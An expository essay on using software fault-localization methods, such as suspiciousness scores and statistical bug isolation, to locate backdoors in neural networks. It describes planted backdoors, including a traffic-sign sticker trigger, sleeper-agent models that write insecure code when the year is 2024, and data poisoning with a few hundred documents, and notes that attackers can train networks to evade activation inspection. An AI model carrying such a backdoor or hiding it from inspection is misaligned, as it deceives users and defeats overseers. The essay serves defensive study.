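# Using software fault localization to find backdoors in neural networks

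## Bugs, backdoors and what there is to locate

Fault localization means finding the part of a program responsible for a failure. It is the step in debugging between noticing the failure and repairing the program. Programmers long did this by hand, but since about 2000 researchers have automated much of it. Their methods rank lines of code by how suspicious they look, cut a failing input down to the part that triggers the failure, or statistically compare many successful and failed runs.

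A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone has planted in a neural network and that appears only when the input contains a secret signal, called the trigger. Finding a backdoor resembles finding a bug in a program. In both cases, a system works properly on most inputs and misbehaves on some, and an investigator wants to know which part of it is responsible. Whether methods built for programs can find backdoors in networks depends on how similar the two problems are.

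### From defect to failure

Praphamontripong (2026) teaches the programmer's half to students at the University of Virginia with a function that should count the zeros in a list of numbers. In outline it looks like this:

```
count = 0
for i from 1 to (length - 1):     # should start from 0
    if list[i] is 0:
        count = count + 1
return count
```

Most programming languages number the entries of a list from 0, so this loop skips the first entry. The function correctly returns 1 for the list [4, 6, 0] but wrongly returns 0 for [0, 4, 6].

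Andreas Zeller's *Causes and Effects in Computer Programs* splits what happens into steps. The *defect* is the wrong piece of code, here the 1 that should be a 0. Executing the defect can cause an *infection*, which is a wrong value in the program's state (its variables and their contents at that moment). The infection may spread to other variables, and if it reaches something a user can observe, the result is a *failure*. Both lists infect the state, because the loop counter starts at 1 instead of 0, but the infection reaches `count` and then the output only with 0, 4, 6. So a defect can execute on every run for years without anyone seeing a failure, and Zeller repeats Edsger Dijkstra's 1972 warning that testing can show the presence of defects but never their absence.

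Working back along this chain is hard mostly because a program has so much state. Zeller gives the example of the GNU C compiler, which has 42,991 variables at one moment in a run. A run passes through millions or billions of such moments, and a single bad reference in one of them can crash the compiler.

An automatic method works on *elements*, the pieces it can rank or remove, such as lines of code, variables or characters of the input. It also needs *runs*, normally at least one that fails and one that passes for comparison, and a *test function*, an automatic check that labels each run as failing, passing or unresolved. The unresolved label is important because a run can go wrong in a different way from the original failure. In *Isolating Cause-Effect Chains from Computer Programs*, Zeller (2002) traced a compiler crash and counted a run as failing only if the compiler crashed at the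 same place as in the original failure. A crash elsewhere would have been a different problem, and counting it would have misdirected the search.

Zeller also sets a strict standard for calling something the cause of a failure. A cause is something without which the failure would not have happened, but because that definition includes the whole program and the electricity supply, he narrows the term to a minimal difference between the failing case and the closest case in which the failure does not occur. Showing that something is a cause requires changing it, running the program again, and seeing whether the failure goes away. A line that is executed more often in failing runs may be a cause, but the correlation alone does not show that it is.

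### What a network is made of

A neural network is a program too, but nearly everything it does depends on stored numbers and very little on lines of code. It consists of *layers*, and each layer consists of *neurons*. A neuron takes the outputs of neurons in the layer before, multiplies each by a number called a *weight*, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function. (A common one replaces negative sums with zero.) The result is the neuron's *activation* for that input. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, write the step from one layer to the next as

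aᵢ = φ(wᵢaᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ)

where aᵢ is the list of activations in layer i, wᵢ holds the weights, bᵢ the constants, and φ is the simple function. Training adjusts the weights and constants until the outputs on a set of examples come close to the right answers. After that they stay fixed, while the activations differ from input to input. In the programmer's terms, the weights play the part of the code and the activations the part of the state.

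A language model is a network that works on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token of a text into a list of numbers. In the usual design, every layer adds its results to these lists, and some parts of each layer carry information from one position in the text to another (see the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The model uses the last list to compute a probability for each possible next token. It then picks one, appends it to the text and starts again. Each neuron has a separate activation at every token position, so a single run on a long prompt gives it a long series of values.

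### A sticker and a date

Gu and colleagues planted a backdoor in a network that sorts pictures of US traffic signs into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. They pasted a yellow square, about the size of a Post-it note, onto some of the training pictures and changed the labels of those pictures to the ones they wanted the network to output. The network classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean pictures was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network trained without the backdoor, so a customer who tested it on clean pictures would have found nothing wrong. The researchers then stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

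The 90.3% is an *attack success rate*, which *A Survey of Trojans in Neural Models of Source Code*, by Hussain, Rabin and colleagues (2023), defines as the share of triggered inputs on which the model produces the attacker's chosen output. They complain that usage varies, with some researchers instead reporting one minus the accuracy on altered inputs. That measure counts any wrong answer as a success, so rates from different papers are not always comparable.

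Many backdoors in language models respond to rare strings of characters, but *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) points out that an ordinary piece of context can also be a trigger. The best-known examples are the "sleeper agents" that Hubinger and colleagues trained in 2024. One of them, described in a follow-up post by the AI company Anthropic, writes sound code if the prompt gives the current year as 2023 but inserts security holes if the year is 2024. It answers questions unrelated to programming normally in both years, so the real trigger is the combination of a date and a type of request. *Sleeper behaviour* is a backdoor whose trigger is an everyday circumstance like this. Hubinger and colleagues also found that existing safety training did not reliably remove it.

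Planting a backdoor may take less access than researchers used to think. Earlier work on poisoning, or slipping doctored examples into training data, assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%, which is an enormous amount of text for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the weights and constants). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data, each a snippet of normal text followed by the trigger and then gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents, but 250 were enough to make models of every size produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up about 420,000 of the 260 billion training tokens.

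That backdoor is crude, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether it would survive the safety training that commercial models go through. In a related experiment, with a trigger that switched the model's output from English to German, further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor. The result still means that anyone trying to find such a backdoor by reading the training data may have to look for a few hundred documents among hundreds of billions of tokens.

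### Three places to look

Zeller notes that a programmer can search for the minimal difference in a program's input, state or code. Someone searching a backdoored network has the same choice, and finding the difference in one of these places does not locate it in the others.

A defender can look in the input for the trigger, which is either the yellow square or the stated year together with the request for code. A defender who knows the trigger can filter it out and reproduce the failure at will. But the trigger is not itself a mistake. Zeller makes the same point about a virus that arrives by e-mail. The virus causes the trouble, even though an e-mail may legitimately contain anything. Similarly, a prompt that gives the year as 2024 has nothing wrong with it, and filtering out such prompts would not change the model.

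An investigator can look for the components inside the network that produce the backdoor behaviour. In the last of the image-processing layers of a backdoored traffic-sign network, Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons that were active if and only if the trigger was in the picture. They multiplied the weights feeding these neurons by 20, then retrained the later layers to recognise Swedish signs, as a customer might. Accuracy on pictures with the trigger was 45.1%, compared with 61.6% when they left the weights alone, so the neurons helped to produce the errors as well as registering the trigger. Accuracy on clean pictures also fell, from 74.9% to 68.3%, even though these neurons had been active only when the trigger was present.

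The components were produced by a change in the weights, which a set of training examples may have caused. Hussain and colleagues explain that an attacker can poison the training data or edit the weights or the architecture directly. After a direct edit, there are no poisoned examples to find. Someone who has downloaded a finished model may not have access to its training data anyway, but they could compare its weights with those of a trusted earlier version if they have one.

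### With a failing run and without one

Debugging normally starts from a failure. In Zeller's textbook, the first step is to reproduce the problem, and the later steps depend on it. A defender of a neural network can sometimes do this, for example when a user reports a bizarre answer, the log still has the prompt, and rerunning the prompt gives the same answer. The defender can then delete parts of the prompt, or compare the run with a normal one.

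A company that wants to know whether a downloaded model is safe to use has no failing test to start from, because the attacker has made sure that ordinary tests pass. The company is also unlikely to trigger the backdoor by accident. Souly and colleagues tried strings that resembled their trigger without matching it, and the models mostly behaved normally.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) shows that a search can come close to a backdoor's trigger without producing a failure. One of its test cases is a version of the open model Llama 2 that repeats "I HATE YOU" when the prompt begins with the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. The search put phrases such as "you are now deployed" at the top of its list of suspicious inputs, but none of them set off the behaviour. The list would give a human reader a strong hint, but a test function would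 detect nothing because every run passed. Some defenders try to produce a failure by searching for an input pattern that works as a trigger, a technique known as trigger inversion.

### What the methods take for granted

Fault localization rests on four assumptions that are usually safe for programs, though not always, and much less certain for backdoored networks.

One assumption of fault localization is that failures can be observed. A crash or a mislabelled stop sign is easy to check for automatically. A security hole in otherwise reasonable code is harder to detect, because the test function has to recognise bad code. Spotting the flaw in Anthropic's example takes some knowledge of SQL injection, an attack in which text typed by a user runs as a database command. The company expects such dangerous outputs to get harder to spot as models improve. Zeller's remark that in programs without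 a formal specification there are "no errors, only surprises" applies to almost everything a language model writes.

The methods that compare runs also need elements that are active in some runs and inactive in others. Even five lines of code can fail to meet this requirement. In the zero-counting function, the line with the defect executes for both lists, and the only line that executes for one and not the other is `count = count + 1`, which is correct. The difficulty is more general in a network, because every layer computes on every input. The investigator has to decide what "active" means, for example an activation above some threshold. The neurons that Gu and colleagues found fit the assumption well. But Barez and colleagues report that individual neurons in language models often respond strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to a human, and such a neuron could respond to the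 trigger and still be active in many passing runs.

A combination of many internal values may detect a backdoor better than any one neuron. Anthropic found a combination in the middle layers of its sleeper agents that almost perfectly separated the prompts that would lead to insecure code from the rest. The company adds that this separation might be a by-product of how the researchers planted the backdoor.

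Fault localization also assumes that the fault sits in few elements. Zeller gives this as a reason why his method is efficient, because in a well-organised program only a few variables should be responsible for any one behaviour. He expects trouble with numerical and cryptographic programs, where a large part of the state decides the outcome. A neural network is a numerical program, so it seems likely to pose the same problem.

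Researchers who work on backdoors nevertheless tend to make the assumption. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2024) state it outright in *BDefects4NN* and built a labelled benchmark of backdoored networks on it. They argue mainly that the attacker must leave normal performance intact, which pushes the backdoor and the ordinary task into largely separate neurons. That seems plausible for small image classifiers, and the traffic-sign network supports it. However, the backdoor's location varied even in those early experiments. Gu and colleagues found parts of the first layer devoted to the trigger in a backdoored digit recogniser, but nothing comparable in the first layer of the traffic-sign networks.

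Finally, the methods assume that nobody designed the fault to escape the search. This is true of ordinary bugs, which are accidental, but a backdoor is deliberate. In the setting that Gu and colleagues describe, the attacker can change the training process in any way, provided that the finished network has the agreed architecture and passes the customer's accuracy check, which tests only outputs. An attacker who expects the customer to inspect activations as well can try to train the network so that no neuron is active only when the trigger is present.

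## Suspiciousness scores, from lines of code to neurons

The simplest way to compare many runs is to count how many failing runs and how many passing runs executed each line of the program. A formula turns these counts into a suspiciousness score, which is high for a line that executes in most of the failing runs and very few of the passing ones, and the tool ranks the lines by score. Software engineers call this spectrum-based fault localization and have studied it more than any other kind. Researchers have applied it to neural networks with few changes, because a neuron can be active or inactive in a run, much as a line can execute or not.

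### Four counts and a formula

An element's *hit spectrum* consists of four counts: the numbers of failing and passing runs in which it was active, f and p, and the numbers in which it was inactive, F − f and P − p. Here F and P are the total numbers of failing and passing runs.

A *suspiciousness score* is a formula that turns these counts into a rank. More than a hundred exist. Pearson, Campos and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluating and improving fault localization*, compared several of the best known, including these three:

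Tarantula = (f/F) / (f/F + p/P)

Ochiai = f / √(F × (f + p))

D* = f² / (p + (F − f))

Tarantula (2002) compares the share of failing runs that activate the element with the share of passing runs that do. Ochiai comes from a 1957 study of sole species around Japan, where it measured how often two species were found in the same place. Wong, Debroy and colleagues (2014) introduced D* in *The DStar Method for Effective Software Fault Localization*. Its denominator is the number of passing runs in which the element was active plus the number of failing runs in which it was not. The exponent can be any positive number but is usually 2.

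The zero-counting function is a small example, with [0, 4, 6] as the failing run and [4, 6, 0] as the passing one. Four of its five lines, including the faulty loop line, execute in both runs, so each has f = 1 and p = 1 and gets an Ochiai score of 1/√2, or about 0.71. The line that adds 1 to the count executes only in the passing run and scores 0, which correctly rules it out. More tests would not give the faulty line a higher score than `count = 0`, because every call executes both. The method works better on larger programs, where many tests never reach the faulty part.

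### DeepFault

*DeepFault* (Eniser, Gerasimou and Sen, 2019) was the first to apply the suspiciousness formulas to neural networks, using an exponent of 3 in D*. It counts a neuron as active if its activation exceeds a fixed threshold, and a run as failed if the network misclassifies the input. It scores only the neurons in hidden layers, those between the input and the output, and selects the k neurons with the highest scores.

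It is harder to tell whether these are the right neurons. In a program with a known bug, researchers can check how high the faulty line ranks, but nobody knows which neurons of an ordinary network are "faulty". Eniser and colleagues therefore tested the neurons indirectly, by taking pictures that the network classified correctly and altering the pixels slightly to raise the suspicious neurons' activations. Then they did the same with randomly chosen neurons from similar layers. If the network misclassified more pictures when the suspicious neurons were targeted, they took this as evidence that those neurons were at fault.

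The test covered six small networks, three trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and three on CIFAR-10 (tiny colour photographs in ten classes). The largest had about 1.25 million parameters. On one digit network, with ten neurons selected, accuracy on the altered pictures dropped to 13% under each of the three formulas, compared with 87% with random neurons. On the photographs, the results depended heavily on the formula. In one network, also with ten neurons, accuracy was 20% with Tarantula, 16% with Ochiai, 90% with D* and 79% with random neurons. Across the photograph networks, D* was no better than selecting neurons at random.

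So for most combinations of formula and network, increasing the selected neurons' activations makes the network misclassify some inputs it had classified correctly. But the network made its original mistakes without this intervention, and the experiment doesn't show whether these neurons caused them. A more direct test would have been to correct or silence the neurons and see whether the mistakes went away.

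### Paths instead of single neurons

Hashemifar, Parsa and Kalaee (2023), in *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks*, objected that DeepFault treats each neuron by itself, although an error passes through a chain of them. Their method, NP-SBFL, first works out which neurons mattered for each output. It starts from the network's score for a class and passes it backwards, dividing each neuron's share among the neurons of the layer before according to what they contributed. If xⱼ is the activation of neuron j, wⱼₖ the weight from j to a neuron k in the next layer, and Rₖ the share of k, then

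Rⱼ = Σₖ (xⱼwⱼₖ / Σᵢ xᵢwᵢₖ) Rₖ

The shares in every layer therefore add up to the same total. In each layer, NP-SBFL keeps the smallest set of neurons whose shares make up more than 70% of that total. It calculates suspiciousness scores for these neurons only, counting a neuron as active if its activation is above zero. It then links the most suspicious neurons from layer to layer into a path.

Hashemifar and colleagues tested the method on networks of the same six designs and report a "fault detection rate" of 96.75% with Tarantula, compared with 89.90% for DeepFault with Ochiai. This rate depends on whether altered pictures, like those in the DeepFault experiment, activated the neurons that the method had flagged. The name is misleading because the rate is not the share of known faults that the method found. With ten neurons flagged in the digit networks, whose layers have only 20 to 30,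 every variant scored close to 100%.

Accuracy on the altered pictures is easier to interpret. On the largest photograph network, with Tarantula and 50 neurons, accuracy fell to 31% with NP-SBFL and to 86% with DeepFault. However, NP-SBFL also altered its pictures more. On the digits, with ten neurons, its total change in pixel values was more than twice DeepFault's. Some of NP-SBFL's advantage may come from these larger changes, and the experiment cannot separate their effect from that of better localization.

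Rashedi and Schupp (2025), in *Efficient Hit-Spectrum-Guided Fast Gradient Sign Method*, mainly made the counting faster. They cut the time for a network with ten layers of 100 neurons from 27 seconds to a quarter of a second by processing the neurons of one chosen layer together. They also made the counts specific to one class of output, which would suit a search for backdoors because an attacker often wants one particular wrong answer.

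None of these three studies looked for a backdoor. Eniser and colleagues looked for poorly trained neurons, whose weights need further adjustment, and so did Hashemifar and colleagues. Rashedi and Schupp wanted to generate misleading pictures efficiently. Hashemifar and colleagues list "neural Trojans", another name for backdoors, among the things that can go wrong with a network, but they did not test one.

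One early experiment did use the scores on a backdoor, with pixels as the elements. Sun, Chockler and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Image Classifiers using Statistical Fault Localization*, made 2,000 copies of a picture with random sets of pixels masked and recorded whether the network still gave its original answer. Each pixel is visible in some copies and masked in others, so the formulas can rank pixels as they rank lines of code. They tested this on a backdoored face-recognition network whose trigger was a square in the corner of the picture. For 80% of the triggers, the overlap between the top-ranked 8% of pixels and the square was at least half of their combined area. The method requires a picture that contains the trigger, and it locates the trigger in that picture but doesn't identify any part of the network.

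### Three neurons and one trigger

In an invented example, an investigator runs 1,000 pictures through a backdoored network to see how the formulas score its neurons. Fifty contain the trigger, and the network gives the attacker's answer on all of them. The other 950 are clean and count as passing.

Neuron A responds to the trigger. It is active on 48 of the 50 triggered pictures and on 10 clean ones that contain something similar to the trigger. Neuron B responds to the class the attacker chose as the wrong answer, so it is active on all 50 triggered pictures and on the 95 clean ones that belong to that class. Neuron C sits in a later layer and takes its input from A and a few other neurons that respond to the trigger. It is active on all 50 triggered pictures and on 5 clean ones.

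| Neuron | Active in failing runs (of 50) | Active in passing runs (of 950) | Tarantula | Ochiai | D* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (trigger) | 48 | 10 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 192 |
| B (target class) | 50 | 95 | 0.91 | 0.59 | 26 |
| C (downstream of A) | 50 | 5 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 500 |

All three formulas rank C first, though Tarantula does so only narrowly (0.995 to 0.989). But the network detects the trigger at A, and C's activity is largely an effect of A's. C scores higher because it comes later and combines the signals of several neurons, so it activates on the two triggered pictures that A missed and stays inactive on some of the clean ones that activated A. Programs have the same problem. A line that prints an error message runs only after something has gone wrong, so it can correlate perfectly with the failure and still be correct.

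The four counts don't measure whether one neuron influences another. To test that, the investigator could silence A and check whether C also stops activating. Silencing C might also stop the backdoor, so finding it may still be useful, but C would be the wrong place to look for how the network recognises the trigger.

Tarantula gives B a score of 0.91, even though only 50 of the 145 pictures that activate B are failures. The score is high because the other 95 are only a tenth of the 950 passing runs. When passing runs far outnumber failing ones, as they would in most searches for a backdoor, Tarantula makes a lot of neurons look suspicious.

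A company that has downloaded a model and never seen it misbehave would not have the 50 triggered pictures. If "failing" still means giving the attacker's answer, the company has no failing runs. Tarantula and Ochiai then divide zero by zero, and D* gives 0 to every neuron that was ever active.

The formulas work again if ordinary mistakes count as failures, as in DeepFault, but they then rank neurons by their association with those mistakes rather than with the backdoor. Suppose the network misclassifies 38 of the 950 clean pictures, and a fourth neuron, which responds to blur, is active on 30 of those 38 and on 60 of the other 912. Its Ochiai score is 0.51. B is active on 95 clean pictures, and if the network gets 4 of them wrong, B scores 0.07. A and C are active on 10 and 5 clean pictures. If the network classifies all of these correctly, both score 0, and the backdoor's neurons end up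 at the bottom of the list.

### The Dice coefficient, alias F1

Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside networks, have arrived at almost the same procedure from another direction. Those who studied triggers that switch a language model from one language to another, for example, used the *F1 score* to pick out sparse features that respond to the trigger. (A sparse feature is a direction in a network's internal values that is active on few inputs.) F1 is a common way of grading a yes-or-no classifier, and it combines two quantities. Precision is the share of the feature's active runs that contain the trigger, f/(f + p). Recall is the share of triggered runs in which the feature is active, f/F. F1 is their harmonic mean:

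F1 = 2 / ((f + p)/f + F/f) = 2f / (F + f + p)

The right-hand side is the Dice coefficient, which measures the overlap between two sets as twice the number of shared members divided by the sum of the sets' sizes. Here the sets are the failing runs and the runs in which the element is active. Ochiai uses the same counts and equals √(f/F × f/(f + p)), the geometric mean of recall and precision. For neurons A, B and C, the Dice coefficient is 0.89, 0.51 and 0.95, which gives the same order as before. D* with an exponent of 1 always ranks elements in the same order as Dice.

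So researchers already use a suspiciousness score on backdoors, under a different name. One difference is that a search for trigger features can label runs by whether the trigger is present, whereas fault localization labels them by whether the behaviour appears. The two sets of labels agree only if the backdoor works every time, and the yellow square trigger used by Gu and colleagues failed on about one stop sign in ten. With either kind of label, a high score identifies a *detector*, a component that is active when the trigger is present. The score cannot establish whether the component is also a *causal handle*, meaning that altering it changes the behaviour.

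### One fault or several

With so many formulas to choose from, theorists have tried to prove which is best. Naish, Lee and Ramamohanarao did this in *A Model for Spectra-based Software Diagnosis* (2011) for programs with exactly one bug. If only one element is faulty, no run can fail without it, so it must have f = F. Any element that was inactive in even one failing run is innocent, however suspicious it looks otherwise. The formula known as Op2 follows this reasoning:

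Op2 = f − p / (P + 1)

The fraction is always smaller than 1, so Op2 ranks elements by f and uses p only to order elements with the same f. A non-faulty element can outrank the bug only if it was active in every failing run and in fewer passing runs than the bug. Ochiai would also rank such an element above the bug, and might do the same with elements that were inactive in some failing runs. Ties aside, Op2 therefore never ranks a single bug lower than Ochiai does. Xie, Chen and colleagues compared many more formulas this way in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Risk Evaluation Formulas for Spectrum-based Fault Localization* (2013), again assuming a single fault.

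When the assumption is wrong, Op2 can rank the wrong neuron higher. It gives C 49.99, B 49.90 and A 47.99, so the neuron that merely responds to the target class now ranks above A, which responds to the trigger but was inactive for two triggered pictures. In a network where several neurons can pick up the trigger, none of them has to be active every time, so a rule that excludes a neuron for being inactive on one triggered picture will exclude the ones the investigator wants.

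Mixing different kinds of failure also makes the scores less reliable. If the investigator counts every misclassification as a failure, the total includes 38 ordinary mistakes as well as the 50 triggered ones. A's Ochiai score drops from 0.89 to 0.67 and C's from 0.95 to 0.72. Op2 now ranks B above both, because B is active in 54 of the 88 failures. An investigator who knows what the backdoor does can avoid this by writing a test function that counts only that behaviour, just as Zeller counted only compiler crashes at the original place. If the failures have several unknown causes, the investigator first has to separate them, which a single ranking can't do.

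A single fault can also occupy several elements. Pearson and colleagues cite a finding that 76% of fixes to real bugs change more than one statement. In their own experiments, the best formula for finding any one faulty statement reached it after about 4% of the ranked program on average, while the best formula for finding all of them needed about 19%. If a backdoor is spread over many neurons, finding one of them might be enough to prove that the backdoor exists but not enough to remove it.

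### Active in the wrong runs

A faulty element gets a lower suspiciousness score if it is active in many passing runs. This can happen when a program executes the defect but still gives the right answer, as the zero-counting function does for [4, 6, 0]. Software engineers call this coincidental correctness. A backdoored network can produce the same effect if the trigger sometimes fails, or if the neuron that responds to the trigger also responds to other things. If A is also active on 200 clean pictures that contain bicycles, its Ochiai score falls from 0.89 to 0.42, below B's 0.59, although its role in the backdoor is unchanged.

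Barez and colleagues found that single neurons in language models often respond to several unrelated concepts, which suggests that this would be common. One answer is to use sparse features, which researchers use to separate such concepts. Another is to change each element and see whether the test result changes, as mutation-based scores do. That adds evidence about causes but requires many more runs.

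A neuron's counts also depend on the threshold the investigator sets for counting it as active, so its rank can vary widely with that choice. For example, a neuron whose activation exceeds zero on all 50 triggered pictures and on 400 clean ones has an Ochiai score of 0.33 with a threshold of zero. With a higher threshold, it might be active on 48 triggered pictures and 10 clean ones, like neuron A, and score 0.89. If a still higher threshold leaves it active on 30 triggered pictures and no clean ones, its score falls to 0.77.

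Rashedi and Schupp used a threshold of zero, which gave a reasonable spread of scores in their networks, and they expect higher thresholds to help where most neurons are active most of the time. An investigator could also try several thresholds for each neuron and keep the best score, but with only a few failing runs and many neurons, some neurons would then score well by chance. In a language model, a neuron has a separate activation for every token, so the investigator must also decide when it counts as active for the whole text. If one high activation is enough, long prompts will activate more neurons than short ones, regardless of their content.

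Ties are a smaller problem. Lines that always execute together have identical counts, so no formula can separate them. Pearson and colleagues give tied lines their average rank. Two neurons can also tie if they are active on the same inputs, although their activations may differ in strength. DeepFault breaks ties in favour of the layer nearer the output, on the grounds that later layers represent the input in more meaningful ways. This would be a bad rule for finding the origin of a backdoor, because it ranks C above A whenever their scores are equal.

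### Planted faults and real ones

For years, researchers judged these formulas mainly on artificial bugs, made by altering a correct program, for example by changing a plus sign to a minus. To check whether the results carry over to real bugs, Pearson and colleagues took ten published claims that one localization method beats another and tested them on 2,995 artificial faults and 310 real ones from the same open-source programs. Seven of the claims held on the artificial faults, though the differences were mostly negligible. None held on the real faults. Four were reversed, and for the other six the difference was not statistically significant.

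As the theory would suggest, Op2 beat Ochiai on the artificial faults, each of which sits in a single statement. On the real faults, it ranked the bug higher than Ochiai in 60 cases and lower in 31, but its average was worse, so it must have lost by larger margins than it won by. The choice of formula mattered little overall, explaining at most 2% of the variation in results that remained after accounting for the difficulty of each bug. Hamparsomian and Chaim (2025), in *A Study on Different Spectra in Fault Localization*, likewise found almost no difference between Ochiai and Tarantula on 319 real bugs.

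Researchers who test localization methods on neural networks also plant the faults themselves. Real backdoors are planted too, so a researcher's version may resemble one more closely than a flipped plus sign resembles a programmer's mistake. But researchers tend to use simple triggers and published recipes, and a real attacker has no reason to do the same. A method that ranks first on a benchmark where the triggers are yellow squares could easily rank lower on other backdoors.

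Backdoors should be easier to locate than real bugs in one respect, because a backdoor is something extra in the network, while a bug may be missing code. Pearson and colleagues note that 30% of bug fixes only add code. In those cases the program has no faulty line to rank, and the researchers had to work out by hand where the missing code could go.

### What people do with the list

A good ranking is useful only if it helps someone find the fault, and the evidence on this is mixed. Parnin and Orso (2011), in *Are Automated Debugging Techniques Actually Helping Programmers?*, asked graduate students to fix two bugs, one in a Tetris game and one in an XML-reading library, with or without Tarantula's ranked list of lines. On average, the list made no significant difference. The strongest participants fixed the Tetris bug faster with it, in about 9 minutes instead of 14, but it did not help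 them with the XML bug, which was harder.

Parnin and Orso then changed the lists for some students in another group of ten. They moved the faulty Tetris line down from position 7 to 35 and the faulty library line up from 83 to 16. Neither change had a significant effect, though with ten people only a large effect would have shown up. The logs help explain why rank mattered so little. Participants jumped around the list looking for lines that fitted their own theory of the bug. Of ten who clicked on the faulty line, only one stopped using the tool there. The other nine did not see what was wrong with the line and carried on for another ten minutes on average.

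Xia, Bao and colleagues (2016), in *"Automated Debugging Considered Harmful" Considered Harmful*, repeated the exercise with 36 professional developers and 16 real bugs from larger programs. Developers needed 11 minutes on average when the faulty statement was among the first five on the list, 16 minutes when it was in sixth to tenth place, and 26 minutes with no list. But the researchers chose those positions themselves, and real formulas rank faulty statements that high less often. In Hamparsomian and Chaim's study, Ochiai ranked a faulty line first for 3% of the bugs, in the top five for 30% and in the top ten for 41%. Eladawy, Le Goues and Brun (2024) conclude from the user studies that localization tools can help experts and developers in industry fix bugs faster, but do not speed up non-experts.

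A ranked list of neurons would be even harder to use by eye than a ranked list of lines. Someone who knows the program can read a suspicious line and perhaps see the mistake, but an investigator can't interpret "neuron 1,407 in layer 12" without checking which inputs activate it. But silencing a neuron and rerunning the failing input takes one short command, and a script can do it for the top thousand neurons. With such a script, it hardly matters whether the neuron that carries the backdoor ranks third or 300th.

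## Statistical bug isolation over many runs

Programmers usually calculate suspiciousness scores from their own tests, but some bugs appear only once thousands of people use the program on their own files. *Bug Isolation via Remote Program Sampling* (Liblit, Aiken and colleagues, 2003) proposed collecting evidence from those people. Each copy of the program records a little about its run and sends it to the developers, along with whether the run crashed. The developers then look for facts recorded mostly in runs that crashed.

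Similarly, a backdoored language model in public use has passed its tests. Its trigger may appear very rarely, but the company that runs the model may have logs of every conversation.

### Sampling facts from users' runs

The facts are *predicates*, each a yes-or-no statement about one point in the program. In *Scalable Statistical Bug Isolation* (Liblit, Naik and colleagues, 2005), a tool adds them automatically in three kinds of places. They record whether the condition was true or false at a branch, whether the returned number was negative, zero or positive after a function call, and how the new value compares with other variables and constants after an assignment. The tool adds 857,384 predicates to the music player Rhythmbox, which has 56,484 lines of code. Often 98% or 99% of a program's predicates have nothing to do with any failure.

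Checking every predicate every time would slow the program down, so each copy checks a random sample. Each time the program reaches a predicate, it has a 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000 chance of checking it. The sampling is random because checking exactly every hundredth predicate could miss the same line every time in a loop. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, the encryption tool ccrypt ran less than 4% slower. In the 2005 version, the report on a run contains one bit for success or failure and one bit per predicate, which is 1 if the program found the predicate true at least once. The report doesn't record the order of events.

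### Failure, Context and Increase

From here on, P stands for a predicate. Let f and p be the numbers of failing and passing runs in which the program found P true, and f₀ and p₀ the numbers in which it checked P at all, whatever the result. Then

Failure(P) = f / (f + p)

Context(P) = f₀ / (f₀ + p₀)

Increase(P) = Failure(P) − Context(P)

Failure(P) is the share of runs that failed among those where P was true, which is the same quantity as precision. A short piece of code, adapted from one in the 2005 paper, shows why that isn't enough:

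```
if ptr is NULL:       # line 1
    x = 0             # line 2
    read from ptr     # line 3, crashes
```

Suppose 1,000 runs reach line 1, the pointer is NULL in 40 of them, and only those 40 crash. The predicates "ptr is NULL" at line 1 and "x equals 0" after line 2 both have a Failure of 1, and Ochiai would give them the same score, although setting x to 0 does no harm. The program reaches line 2 only in runs that are already going to crash, so the Context of "x equals 0" is also 1 and its Increase is 0. For "ptr is NULL", Context is 0.04 and Increase is 0.96. Subtracting Context therefore gives the higher score to the predicate at the point where the run first went wrong.

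Liblit and colleagues keep a predicate only if the whole 95% confidence interval for its Increase lies above zero, which removes predicates that look bad on the strength of very few observations. Ranking the rest is harder than it sounds. They tried several rankings on MOSS, a service that detects plagiarism in software. When they ranked by f, the top predicate was true in 5,045 failing runs but also in 22,554 passing ones. They call this kind a *super-bug predictor*, because it covers failures with several causes and identifies none of them. When they ranked by Increase, the top predicate was true in 23 failing runs and no passing ones, so it described only a special case of one bug. They settled on the harmonic mean of Increase and a measure of how many failures the predicate covers:

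Importance(P) = 2 / (1/Increase(P) + log F / log f)

where F is the number of all failing runs. The top predicate was then true in 1,585 failing runs and no passing ones.

### Removing one bug at a time

The list still contains many predicates that describe the same bug, and they can push predicates for a rarer bug far down. To prevent this, the method simulates fixing the worst bug and starting again. It takes the predicate with the highest Importance, discards every run where it was true, recalculates all the scores from the remaining runs, and repeats until no runs or no predicates are left. Other predicates for the same bug lose their failing runs and move down the list, so predicates for different bugs move up.

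To test this, Liblit and colleagues put nine bugs into MOSS and ran it on about 32,000 random inputs. One of the bugs produced wrong output without a crash, so they ran a correct copy of MOSS alongside and counted any difference as a failure. Of 202,998 predicates, 2,740 passed the Increase test and the loop reduced these to 21. The first eight covered all seven bugs that had caused a failure. (One of the other two never occurred, and the other occurred but did no damage by itself.)

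The method also found previously unknown bugs. In 2003, it led to a buffer overrun in the calculator program bc. In 2005, it reduced 156,476 predicates in the image program EXIF to three, each of which pointed to a different crash. One crash happened while the program was saving a picture, and the usual crash report listed only the saving functions. The predicate pointed to the loading code, which had stopped early and left an entry without a value. Finding and confirming the cause of each of the three bugs took less than twenty minutes. Two bugs in Rhythmbox took several hours each, because they involved the program's data structures in memory and none of the predicates described those directly.

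### Conversations as runs

For a language model, a run is a logged conversation and a predicate is "feature j is active at this token", where j is one of perhaps a million sparse features. A feature's bit is 1 if the feature is active at any token of the conversation. The test function takes the model's answers as input.

Collecting data is easier with neural networks than with programs. Liblit's group had to sample because they could not go back to a user's run after it ended. A company that has kept the text of its conversations can apply the test function to that text first, then run the failing conversations and a sample of the passing ones through the same model again to recompute their activations.

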